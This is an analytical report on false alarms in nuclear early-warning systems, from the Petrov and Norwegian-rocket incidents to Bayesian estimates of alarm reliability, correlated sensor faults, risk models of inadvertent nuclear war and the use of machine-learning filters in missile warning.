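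Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, but they have good evidence for it. A line drawn from the satellite through Malmstrom would have hit the sun at the moment the siren sounded. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began stationing another satellite over the Atlantic, where it would view the same missile fields from a very different angle. However, the research institute Chatham House reports that Petrov checked other Oko satellites and found matching readings. A satellite in a different position should not have seen the same reflection, so either the other readings were not independent or this part of the story is wrong.

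Petrov doubted the computer's warning partly because he had often heard in briefings that an American attack would be massive, and he did not think anyone would start a war with five missiles from a single base. This reasoning was sensible for an all-out attack, but it could have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with a small strike.

Petrov was also suspicious because the alert was so strong. A detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure a real launch could pass all of them in those conditions. An officer who knew the software less well might have taken the same result as proof, but Petrov had spent several weeks debugging the main computer and knew that his superiors had rushed the system into service.

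The lack of confirmation from other sources was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Operators watching for missiles by other means told Petrov they could see none, but poor weather had prevented a visual check. Russia Matters lists the lack of ground radar detections among his reasons for judging the alarm false. But the radars could detect missiles from Montana only in roughly the last 15 minutes of a half-hour flight, and by Russia Matters' account Petrov had 10 minutes to decide, so he could not have expected a detection yet. Chatham House adds that he had a gut feeling that the United States would not attack in this way.

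Stanislav Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported the missile alert as a malfunction, although the rules required him to rely on the computer's readings. He later said the odds that the alert was real had been 50-50. He became sure it was false only after 23 minutes, when there had still been no explosions.

Petrov may not have been able to hide the warning from the Soviet General Staff. According to Russia Matters, the alerts had already gone there automatically. Forden and colleagues say only that this was possible, and Chatham House leaves the question open. If the General Staff had the alerts, Petrov was advising people who already knew about them. The popular story is that he prevented a nuclear war by keeping the warning to himself. The BBC's introduction says that he decided not to report the launches, although he describes his telephone call later in the same article.

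The BBC also presents retaliation as the Soviet protocol. Chatham House thinks it more likely that Soviet forces planned to launch under attack, firing after the first enemy warheads had exploded but before the rest arrived. Three levels of command stood above Petrov's centre, and officers at any of them might have spotted the mistake. If they had all believed the warning, the next step would probably have been a preliminary command to prepare the missile forces for a later launch order.

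This account is more convincing than the one in which a single officer kept a computer's false alarm from starting a nuclear war. However, it depends on Soviet commanders' plans, and nobody can be sure that frightened leaders would have followed them. Petrov did not know what would happen if he confirmed the attack, and his judgment was good whichever account is right.

### The Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995

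By January 1995, scientists had launched more than 600 rockets from the Andøya range in northern Norway. On 25 January, a Norwegian and American team launched a much bigger one, the Black Brant XII, to study the northern lights. It had four stages and reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe.

Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia could not identify the Norwegian rocket. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), its altitude and range resembled those of a Trident II, a missile carried by US submarines. When the rocket's stages separated, the radar showed several objects, which looked like several missiles. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) note that one missile from a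 submarine in those waters could have dropped eight warheads on Moscow within 15 minutes.

Petrov's argument about small numbers would not have helped here, because Russian officers feared that the United States might begin a massive attack by exploding a single warhead at high altitude to blind their radars. Several Russian press accounts collected in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) mention this fear. A lone missile rising steeply from the Norwegian Sea would look like the start of such an attack.

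The radar crews kept tracking the rocket, and after about eight minutes senior officers concluded that it was heading far out to sea. According to Blair and colleagues, this was only a few minutes before the deadline for responding to a nuclear attack.

Norway had announced the launch in advance. On 21 December 1994 its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo that three research rockets would go up between 15 January and 10 February. The letter described the Black Brant XII as a four-stage rocket whose last stage was expected to land in the Arctic Ocean, roughly 1,800 kilometres north of the launch site. An officer who had the letter could have checked the rocket's path against it.

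In most accounts, the letter got lost in the Russian bureaucracy. But an official may have passed it on correctly without anyone noticing that this rocket would be unusually large. The letter gave landing areas so that ships could avoid them, but it did not give the altitude or mention any difference from earlier launches. After hundreds of harmless rockets, an officer might easily have treated the letter as routine. If so, a sentence about the rocket's size might have prevented the alarm, but faster delivery would not have.

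How far up the alarm went is much less clear. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president to military commanders. Blair and colleagues accept that he did. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". According to EUCOM's history, Russia also put its nuclear forces on alert. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the system activated the briefcase automatically but that the alert reportedly never reached the crews at missile bases.

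Podvig doubts that Yeltsin was involved on the day. He told Russia Matters that the alarm probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army and went no higher. He finds it plausible that officials staged the scene with the briefcase the next day, and he rated the danger at three out of ten. But in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2005), Podvig had written that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command, and that Russia had never officially disclosed the details.

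Several people had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya had damaged the Russian army's reputation, and within two days the newspaper Kommersant suggested that Yeltsin had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's power. Yeltsin said that somebody might have been testing Russia because the media kept calling its army weak. Sources later quoted in Izvestia said that the missile-warning officers wanted to prove their worth because a rival service was trying to take over their system.

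Yeltsin's account may still be true, but these motives are a good reason not to rely on it alone. There is much stronger evidence that radar crews mistook the rocket for a possible missile, and that the doubt lasted several minutes, than that Yeltsin considered a nuclear strike.

Some retellings turn those minutes into an hour. *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (McKevitt, 2026) describes a brush with disaster lasting just over an hour that afternoon. That hour ran from 13:46 GMT, when the Interfax news agency falsely reported that Russia had shot down an incoming missile, to 14:52, when the report was corrected. Norway's letter had set the launch window to close at noon local time, more than two and a half hours before the first report. Journalists and currency traders were anxious during that hour, long after the radar crews had finished with the rocket.

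In January 1999 Russian sensors detected another Norwegian research rocket. A military spokesman announced the same day that the rocket's path posed no threat, in what the Jamestown Foundation (1999) calls a matter-of-fact statement.

### What gave the mistakes away

The sensors in these five incidents detected something real but could not identify it as harmless, because it was rare and their designers had not prepared for it. The computers' stated confidence did not help, because a figure such as 99.9 per cent could reflect how closely a signal resembled a missile but could not account for a cause that nobody had thought of.

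People needed knowledge from outside the sensor data to recognise these causes. Holmes worked out that the radar's pulses could reach the Moon. Petrov knew the faults of his software and what his superiors expected of an American attack. A catalogue of objects in orbit could identify a falling rocket body, and a letter from Oslo could have identified the Black Brant. In March 1980 and January 1995, further tracking ended the doubt, but only because there was time to wait. Officers may not have that time when a missile appears to come from a submarine close to the coast.

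Engineers can filter out a known cause of false alarms, and after the 1983 alarm Soviet engineers rewrote the program to screen out reflections. However, GAO warned that false reports like those of October 1979 and March 1980 could recur "because no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Machine-learning models have a similar weakness under distribution shift, when their input differs from their training data.

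### The limits of incident records

Most of what the public knows about the 1983 alarm comes from Petrov. The Soviet authorities kept it secret until the early 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded Soviet missile defence, disclosed it. Chatham House based its account mainly on interviews Petrov gave years later. Investigators in 1983 criticised him for not writing down what happened at the time, so there may never have been a good record of those minutes. One semi-official Russian history even dates the alarm to July. The Soviet Union also seems to have had its own accident with a training tape in the 1970s, but published sources mention it only briefly.

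The American records have gaps too. The Institute for Defense Analyses (1975) included an official account of the Moon alarm in a Top Secret study of how US command and warning systems developed, but the government has released only part of the study. Popular versions have added details that cannot be true. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* says that the radars at Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England failed to confirm the attack. Ray's history shows that neither was operating yet, since Clear began in 1961 and Fylingdales in 1963.

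GAO's report is inconsistent about the Mt. Hebo radar, linking it to the October 1979 alarm on one page and to the March 1980 alarm on the next. Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 nobody had kept records of when computers or communications equipment sent out false warning data, so NORAD's spokesmen could only estimate how often it had happened.

Published cases include only the false alarms that somebody chose to reveal, so they probably give a distorted picture of how often false alarms happen and how serious they are. Officers who dismiss an odd reading in a few seconds have little reason to write about it, so the well-known incidents are likely to be more dramatic than the typical one. Secrecy may also be hiding some incidents that were worse.

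It is even harder to judge from these records how well people catch mistakes. Every known alarm ended without a nuclear launch, but that could have happened with excellent checks, or with mediocre ones if most of the alarms happened to come at quiet times or look implausible. RAND observed in 2016 that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

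Petrov was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill. He believed that the other officers on his team, who were professional soldiers trained to follow orders, would have reported the alarm as a real attack. Nobody can know whether he was right, or what their commanders would have done.

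## How often false alarms occur and how much a warning proves

NORAD's counts of its conferences are more complete than histories of well-known incidents because they include the many conferences that led to no further action.

### The conference counts

Hart and Goldwater reported that command posts held 3,703 routine missile display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, about seven a day. They held another 147, about one every four days, to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. There were four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences.

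Not all of these were false alarms. The routine conferences dealt with real things that sensors had picked up, or with sensors that staff had moved or adjusted. Even the 147 could include real launches, since a test missile may look threatening until its path becomes clear. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that computers or communications equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, but the faulty chip of 1980 alone produced three cases in ten days.

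A few years later, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, printed a longer run of figures, the yearly totals supplied by NORAD.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
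| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold in six years. Marsh did not think the system was getting worse, because NORAD was calibrating more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling a conference. NORAD also recorded test launches that intelligence had predicted. These explanations are plausible, but the table does not separate test launches from false alarms, so it cannot show how much of the rise each one explains.

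The zeros after 1980 may also partly reflect a change in procedures. Marsh wrote that NORAD's procedures had changed, and that its commander would now probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm a launch. A fault that led to a threat assessment conference in 1980 might therefore have ended at a lower level in 1983. Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, told Congress in September 1985 that false events "have not stopped", but he gave no number (Bowsher, 1985, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*).

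Even the count of serious alarms is uncertain. On 21 June 1978, a computer mistake at a radar in North Dakota led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference call. Odom (1978) told Brzezinski that day in *Daily Report Item* that it was the third such call of the year. NORAD's table lists only two for all of 1978. Either Odom included a call that NORAD classed differently, or the table is incomplete.

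*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that NORAD had chosen not to release false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. The best public data is therefore more than forty years old and describes sensors and procedures that have since changed.

### Bayes' rule

An officer facing an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on both the sensor's accuracy and the base rate, which is how common attacks are. If attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate sensor will give mostly false alarms.

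Bayes' rule combines the two. Take the chance that an attack happens and the sensor reports it, then divide by the chance of getting an alarm for any reason, true or false. As a formula, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

Suppose, using invented figures, that the probability of an attack on any given day before an alarm, called the prior, is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that each sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without an attack. Each sensor would then give a false alarm about once every three years.

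Over ten million such days, an attack would come on 100, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms on the other days. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so a single alarm raises the chance of attack to about 1 per cent. That is a thousandfold increase, but the alarm is still almost certainly false. People can easily mistake a false alarm rate of one day in a thousand for a 99.9 per cent chance that an alarm is real.

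A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Both sensors will report about 98 of the 100 attacks, but their false alarms will coincide on only about ten days. When both sound an alarm, the chance of an attack therefore rises to about 91 per cent.

If the second sensor detects nothing, that is also evidence. If it should detect 99 per cent of attacks, the chance of attack falls to about 1 in 10,000. Officers reasoned roughly this way in November 1979, when their screens showed a mass attack and the satellites showed none. Odom made the same argument about the North Dakota radar, which was among the last sensors an incoming missile would reach. If the earlier sensors had detected nothing, an attack was very unlikely.

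The arithmetic is sound, but nobody can measure the prior probability of a nuclear missile attack, because none has ever occurred. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of US warning systems, treats probability as a degree of belief and acknowledges that the figures may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. Two well-informed officers could start from priors that differ by a factor of a hundred, and neither could prove the other wrong.

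### When two sensors share a fault

The 91 per cent figure holds only if errors are independent. They are not independent in a common-cause failure, where a single fault makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. *Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarises a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary. Carter thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports on the same day unless they shared a way of failing.

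Suppose a shared fault copies a tenth of one sensor's false alarms into the other's channel. Over the ten million days, this adds about 1,000 false double alarms to the handful that coincide by chance. Because only 98 double alarms are real, the chance that a double alarm signals an attack falls to about 9 per cent.

Machine learning might make each channel more accurate. If it cut false alarms tenfold but the channels still shared a tenth of the remainder, the chance of an attack after two alarms would be about 49 per cent, up from 9 per cent. That is still well below the figure for the original, less accurate sensors when they were independent.

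| Illustrative case, over ten million days | Real attacks that both sensors report | False alarms from both sensors | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| A tenth of false alarms shared | 98 | 1,009 | 9% |
| False alarms cut tenfold, a tenth still shared | 98 | 100 | 49% |
| False alarms cut tenfold, all of the remainder shared | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |

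The last case is the most worrying, because a filter may learn to reject the common false alarms that affect one sensor at a time but not the rarer ones that affect both. Tests of each channel would show a tenfold improvement, but a double alarm would be no stronger evidence than before. Independence between checks can therefore matter more than the accuracy of each. If the channels shared a tenth of their errors, engineers would have to cut each channel's false-alarm rate a hundredfold to get back to 91 per cent.

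A shared fault is also hard to discover from experience. At the example's rates, each sensor would give about 11 false alarms in 30 years. Even if a tenth of them were shared, the chance of seeing no shared alarm in that period would be nearly one in three. A better method is to trace which computers, software and links the channels have in common. A machine-learning model that fuses data from both sensors would be one such shared component.

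Engineers sometimes create a common cause of error while fixing another problem. In 1985, the computers at NORAD and the other command posts did not process data identically, so the same input could lead to different assessments. Bowsher listed this as a defect, and the Air Force had removed about half of the differences. Identical processing would spare officers some confusing disagreements, but a programming error would then produce the same wrong answer at every post.

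*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) allows for correlated signals in a related problem, where an intelligence analyst must either alert a leader at once or wait to learn more. If the next signal comes from the same source as the last, waiting for it uses up time and adds little information.

### The same alarm in a crisis

A crisis raises the prior probability of attack, so identical data on the screen can imply a much higher chance that an attack is under way. If the chance of attack on a given day rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 and the sensors stay the same, a single alarm implies about a 50 per cent chance of attack, compared with 1 per cent in quiet times. If the prior rises to 1 in 100, one alarm implies about a 91 per cent chance, the same as two independent alarms in quiet times.

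Officers are right to take a warning more seriously when an attack is more likely. But the estimate of that likelihood comes from people's judgment of an adversary, which may be wrong. A false alarm and a mistaken fear of attack can then together make officers very confident that missiles are in the air, although neither is evidence of it.

NORAD's procedures seem to have allowed for this combination. *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (assessments of how likely an attack was). Positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, strategic intelligence might already be positive, so a false alarm from a single sensor would be enough to justify a high-confidence warning.

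The example's numbers make it hard to justify giving intelligence the same weight as a second sensor alarm. A second, independent alarm multiplies the odds of attack by 990. To match that, intelligence would have to raise the chance of an attack that day from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. Such an increase might be reasonable at the worst moment of something like the Cuban missile crisis, but general tension is weak evidence for it.

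Blair wrote that in a nuclear crisis, NORAD would also treat an unexplained sensor outage as a positive indication of attack. NORAD worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor before an attack. An outage is some evidence of attack if sabotage is a serious possibility, but equipment also fails for ordinary reasons. According to sources cited by Barrett and colleagues, Russian procedures were somewhat similar. In a crisis, Russian radars could send out a missile attack signal without satellite confirmation, although the criteria for identifying a target might then be stricter.

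The sensors' false alarm rate might also rise in a crisis, because both sides move forces and fly more aircraft, and operators may lower detection thresholds for fear of missing an attack. More false alarms would make each warning weaker evidence of an attack, at a time when people would be more inclined to believe it.

A recent false alarm can make officers more likely to dismiss the next warning. Marsh pointed out that once officers have decided an alarm is false, they take a second one as further evidence that the system has failed. This is sensible if both alarms come through the same channel, but dangerous if the second comes from a sensor that the fault could not have affected.

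### Models of inadvertent nuclear war

Several researchers have used NORAD's counts to estimate the risk of inadvertent nuclear war, in which a country launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. Their estimates differ widely, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people behave and whether events are independent.

Marsh compared two policies for a US nuclear launch. The first allowed a launch on an alarm from one kind of sensor. For this policy, she used the rate of threat assessment conferences, about one a year, as the rate of dangerous alarms. An accidental war might then come after as little as a year if a president chose to retaliate. This was a lower bound because a false alarm would have to last long enough to persuade the president. The second policy required alarms from both satellites and radars. Marsh assumed that false alarms arrive at random and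 independently. She calculated that, for an apparent ICBM attack, false alarms from both would overlap by at least three minutes, the time needed to launch, about once in 19,467 years.

Marsh concluded that the United States would "probably never" launch by accident under this stricter policy. But that conclusion depends almost entirely on assuming that false alarms in the two kinds of sensor are independent. If one false alarm in a hundred affected both kinds, a double alarm would occur about once a century at the same overall rate of false alarms. The two alarms would still have to match on the missiles' origin and destination, but simulated data from a single test scenario could easily produce that match.

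In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) reached a much more alarming result. They used NORAD's data on false alarms, assumed a launch-on-warning posture, and found that a lengthy crisis had about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They did not estimate how often such crises occur, so their figure cannot be turned into an annual risk without further assumptions.

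In this kind of model, the danger comes from alarms that officers cannot resolve before the time for a decision runs out. If the time to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, the chance that it exceeds the decision time is e^(−w/y), where w is the decision time and y is the average time to resolve an alarm. Barrett and colleagues later used a central value of 3.5 minutes for resolving an alarm. For American leaders launching on warning, their central value for the time to decide on an ICBM attack was about 20 minutes, which would leave only about 0.3 per cent of alarms unresolved. For a submarine attack, the central decision time was 3.25 minutes, which would leave about 40 per cent unresolved.

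At NORAD's 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would include about 21 conferences on possible threats. The chance that at least one outlasted the decision time would be about 6 per cent if all of them looked like ICBM attacks, and close to 100 per cent if all looked like submarine attacks. Wallace and colleagues did not use these inputs, but the results show how a small change in the assumed warning time could produce almost any answer. Barrett and colleagues also acknowledged that the exponential distribution was based more on mathematical reasoning than on data.

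Marsh had already criticised a 1984 version of this approach by Sennott and Crissey. They treated every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm took too long to resolve. Marsh objected, with good reason, that NORAD defined false alarms more narrowly and that people had to decide whether to retaliate. The length of a conference may also be a poor measure of doubt, since on 3 June 1980 staff at the command posts kept talking long after they had decided that the data was false.

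In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) modelled the reliability of the American warning system under four policies for responding to an attack, including waiting for impact before launching.

Barrett and colleagues produced the most detailed of these models in 2013. They used a fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of failures lead to an accident. In the main path, a false alarm becomes serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers take it to the country's leader, and the leader orders a launch. The researchers multiplied the probabilities along each path, added the paths together, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different inputs to reflect their uncertainty.

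The study used NORAD's alarm rates for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that Russia's system behaved similarly. It put the most likely chance of a US–Russian crisis at 2 per cent a year, counting the Cuban missile crisis as one crisis in 50 years, and assumed that a crisis would last between 13 and 30 days. In the main case, the estimated chance of inadvertent war each year had a mean of 2 per cent, a median of 0.9 per cent and a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. Crises accounted for about half of the risk despite being rare.

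The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch if a false alarm reached them. No leader has ever done so, so the researchers began by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusted for cases in which a leader had held back. For quiet times they counted only one such case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives an average chance of one in three. For a crisis they had no cases, so the average stayed at one in two.

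These numbers reflect a lack of evidence much more than anything known about presidents. Oddly, counting fewer past false alarms can raise them. If Podvig is right that the 1995 alarm never reached Yeltsin on the day, removing it would raise the assumed chance of a launch in quiet times from a third to a half. As the researchers acknowledged, assuming fewer past false alarms also makes each one seem more likely to reach a leader, because fewer would have been resolved before reaching one. When they assumed that no leader would launch in quiet times, the average risk fell to about 1 per cent a year.

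The historical record rules out only the highest estimates of the risk of inadvertent war. The researchers calculated that 37 years without such a war were statistical grounds to reject an annual risk above 8 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, there would still be a 47 per cent chance of getting through 37 years without one. The record is also consistent with a risk a hundred times lower.

Other estimates appear to support a figure of around 1 per cent. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues for applying methods from nuclear power and spaceflight to the failure of deterrence, but acknowledges that the transfer is difficult. Barrett and colleagues report that Hellman put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1 per cent a year. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, put the probability at more than 50 per cent over the 66 years from 1945, or about 1 per cent a year if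 the risk was steady.

This agreement is weaker than it looks. Hellman and Lundgren estimated a broader risk that includes wars that begin without a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues also took their crisis rate from Hellman, so those two estimates are not fully independent.

The comparisons within the 2013 model are more useful than its totals. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year, because officers had longer to resolve an alarm. The direction of that result should hold even if the totals are badly wrong. But the model leaves out some routes to war. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a later paper by Barrett for RAND, widened the definition of inadvertent war to include a country misreading an event as a provocation, which might start a conflict without any missile warning.

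Barrett and colleagues also treated most inputs as unrelated, so a crisis in their model did not itself make false alarms more common. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes how to avoid this assumption by giving each step a probability that depends on the steps before it. Doing this for early warning would require knowing how often a fault in one channel also appears in another, and no government has published that figure.

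## How machine learning is used in warning and how bad data misleads it

NORAD's conference counts stop in the 1980s, but the US Space Force has since published a figure for an earlier stage of the process. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force staff follow more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one, which means only about five are real. The Space Force wants to do much of this sorting with machine learning, in which software derives rules from past examples.

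### What is in service and what is planned

The evidence for the clearest case of machine learning in live missile warning comes from the software's developer. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted new software for processing data from infrared satellites, as part of FORGE, a programme to rebuild the satellites' ground systems. SciTec (2025), the company that wrote the software, credits "AI/ML throughout the stack" with making the system more sensitive, so that it detects fainter missiles sooner and tracks them for longer. Space Operations Command and Space Systems Command each announced the delivery and praised the software's accuracy, but neither mentioned AI.

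SciTec did not say in its announcement which steps use learned models. It is also unclear whether the software already contributes to the warnings sent to NORAD. Space Operations Command wrote of helping the "downrange warfighter", which suggests the software is meant to warn of shorter-range missiles aimed at troops.

More detail has been published about Northrop Grumman's filter for false missile tracks, but its present status is uncertain. A track is the path that software draws through a series of detections. The filter compares dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, with those of archived real and false tracks. Sodders reported that, in a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event. The company's web page *Ground Systems* gives a figure of 70 per cent.

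The Space Force planned to accept the filter by March 2025, and Reim expected it to enter use that year (*New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*). No public announcement seems to have followed. The filter may be in use, delayed, dropped, or merged into FORGE, which processes data from the same satellites.

Published descriptions also differ on what happens to a track that the filter rejects. Sodders wrote of reducing the false events "presented to operators". But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET, a defence news outlet, that the software would still show a doubtful track to the operator, with a note that it did not look like a real missile. Removing the track saves the operator more work but could hide a real launch. Showing it is safer only if the operator still checks it carefully.

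The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, is at a much earlier stage. Its request *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, which has a deadline of 24 September 2026, asks companies for software to fuse live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, maps and classified intelligence reports. The software must attach confidence scores, its reasoning and the provenance of the data to its output. It must display data within five seconds of receiving it, and preferably within two.

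DIU wants both displays for people and direct links to other machines. The alerts should be usable whether an analyst approves each step, a person only supervises, or the process is fully automated. The request does not mention nuclear warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes it as a missile-defence project and lists two partnerships with similar aims between arms makers and AI companies. The system would still use the kinds of sensors that nuclear warning uses.

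A 2020 award summary reproduced by Inknowvation describes prototype software meant to stop missile-defence radars from following harmless objects. Its developers had by then demonstrated it only on a stand-in problem.

Admiral Richard Correll, the current head of Strategic Command, wants to combine space sensors and intelligence to detect threats better, and expects AI to flag signs of change long before an analyst could. But GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he thinks the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technology. His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, promised in 2025 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes that promise alongside a policy statement that Congress had passed a few months earlier. In the statement, Congress said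 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and named the working of the weapons, the validation of orders and the need for human action in carrying them out. It did not name warning data, although Cotton's word "informing" arguably covers it.

Much less is public about other nuclear states. The Pentagon's 2024 report on Chinese forces describes new satellites and radars for what it calls an "early warning counterstrike" posture, but new sensors do not prove that China uses machine learning to process their data. Governments have mostly made promises about decisions rather than warning. Britain and France joined the United States in 2022 in a pledge worded much like Cotton's. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves both countries free to automate the warning that precedes it. Russia joined neither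 statement.

### The case for these tools

Operators have to sort about 217 possible events a day, which an 80 per cent cut would reduce to 43. The workload is likely to grow, because more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, as Stengel told C4ISRNET. Without a better filter, commanders can raise the detection threshold and miss faint missiles, or keep it where it is and risk that operators who dismiss hundreds of false tracks a day will dismiss a real one out of habit. A learned filter might reduce both kinds of error, because it weighs dozens of features together, while a simple threshold uses one.

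Machine learning can also help find faulty equipment. In *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018), Hundman, Constantinou, Laporte and colleagues trained networks to predict the readings from a NASA satellite and a Mars rover. The system issued an alert when the real readings departed from the prediction. It found 80 per cent of the known anomalies, and about seven in eight of its alerts were correct. Wu and Keogh later argued that many anomalies in that data were so obvious that a one-line rule would have found them.

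The same could be said of the faulty chip of June 1980, which reported that 220 missiles had already landed. An ordinary rule could have rejected that message. Learned models are more useful for faults that no one has thought to write a rule for. A model might have detected that an echo from the Moon, or sunlight off a cloud, looked unlike any launch in the archive, even without identifying the cause.

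The last advantage is speed. In November 1979, officers took about a minute to notice that the sensors contradicted their screens. Software could make the same comparison in seconds. Saving a minute would matter a great deal in a submarine attack, which leaves only a few minutes to respond.

Software could also run checks that an officer has no time for. It could look up every object due to fall out of orbit, calculate whether the sun, a cloud and a satellite are in line, and search foreign launch notices for a rocket from northern Norway. People eventually resolved several past alarms with these checks, or could have. A program that ran them immediately would make a mistaken launch less likely, and it would need no authority over weapons.

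These benefits all depend on the data being what it appears to be. Live sensor data goes through ground processing and filters, is turned into a fused picture or a summary, and then reaches an officer. Copies also go into archives that engineers use to train the next version of the software. Bad data can enter by either route, and an error in the archive may affect live warnings years later.

### Learning from the wrong examples

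A filter like Northrop Grumman's learns from labels that mark which old tracks were real. If someone has stored tracks from an exercise as real launches, the filter will learn that real missiles look like the simulated ones. Under the 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed, operators begin a voice report in an exercise by saying "exercise" three times. Everyone on the call will understand that the report is part of an exercise, but the archive of tracks won't show this unless someone enters it.

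Warning systems will probably handle more simulated data in future. Northrop Grumman has a two-year, $68.8 million order to develop simulated threats for missile-defence work and training, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Northrop Grumman demonstrates simulation technology for integrated missile defense*. DIU counts the ability to generate or use synthetic data, and support for automated retraining, as advantages in a bid. Both are reasonable to want, but together they make it easier for a mislabelled simulation to change a model.

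Even carefully assembled data sets contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten test sets that researchers had relied on for years. They used software to flag suspicious labels and had people check them. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong, and in some cases correcting them changed which of two models scored higher.

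Trained missile-warning staff have better information than the people who labelled those images and texts, so their error rate should be much lower, but it would have to be extremely low to be harmless. With 1,200 false tracks for every real one, if staff mislabelled just one false track in a thousand as real, the examples labelled "real" would include more false tracks than real ones.

The shortage of real events also makes the filter's trial hard to interpret. Sodders gave no breakdown of the 100,000 tracks. If they had the same mix as the monthly figures, only about 83 were real. A filter that wrongly discarded 3.5 per cent of real events would have about a one in twenty chance of keeping all 83. If the trial had included 10,000 real events, discarding none of them would suggest an error rate below about 0.03 per cent.

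Models may have plenty of real launches to learn from, depending on what counts as an event. DVIDS's *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* reports that the US Missile Warning Center processed more than 7,700 missile events under one recent commander, during the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Even if that command lasted three years, the rate was more than 200 a month, around 40 times what Sodders's ratio implies. The wars explain some of the gap, but the two figures probably also count different things.

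None of those launches was a nuclear attack on North America. It is an open question whether software can learn about such an attack from lesser events, but weather forecasting offers a close parallel. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh, Zand and colleagues trained versions of one AI weather model on data from 1979 to 2015. They removed every strong tropical cyclone (categories 3 to 5) from one version's training data and tested that version on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. It forecast ordinary weather as well as the full version did, but it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker storms and could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately.

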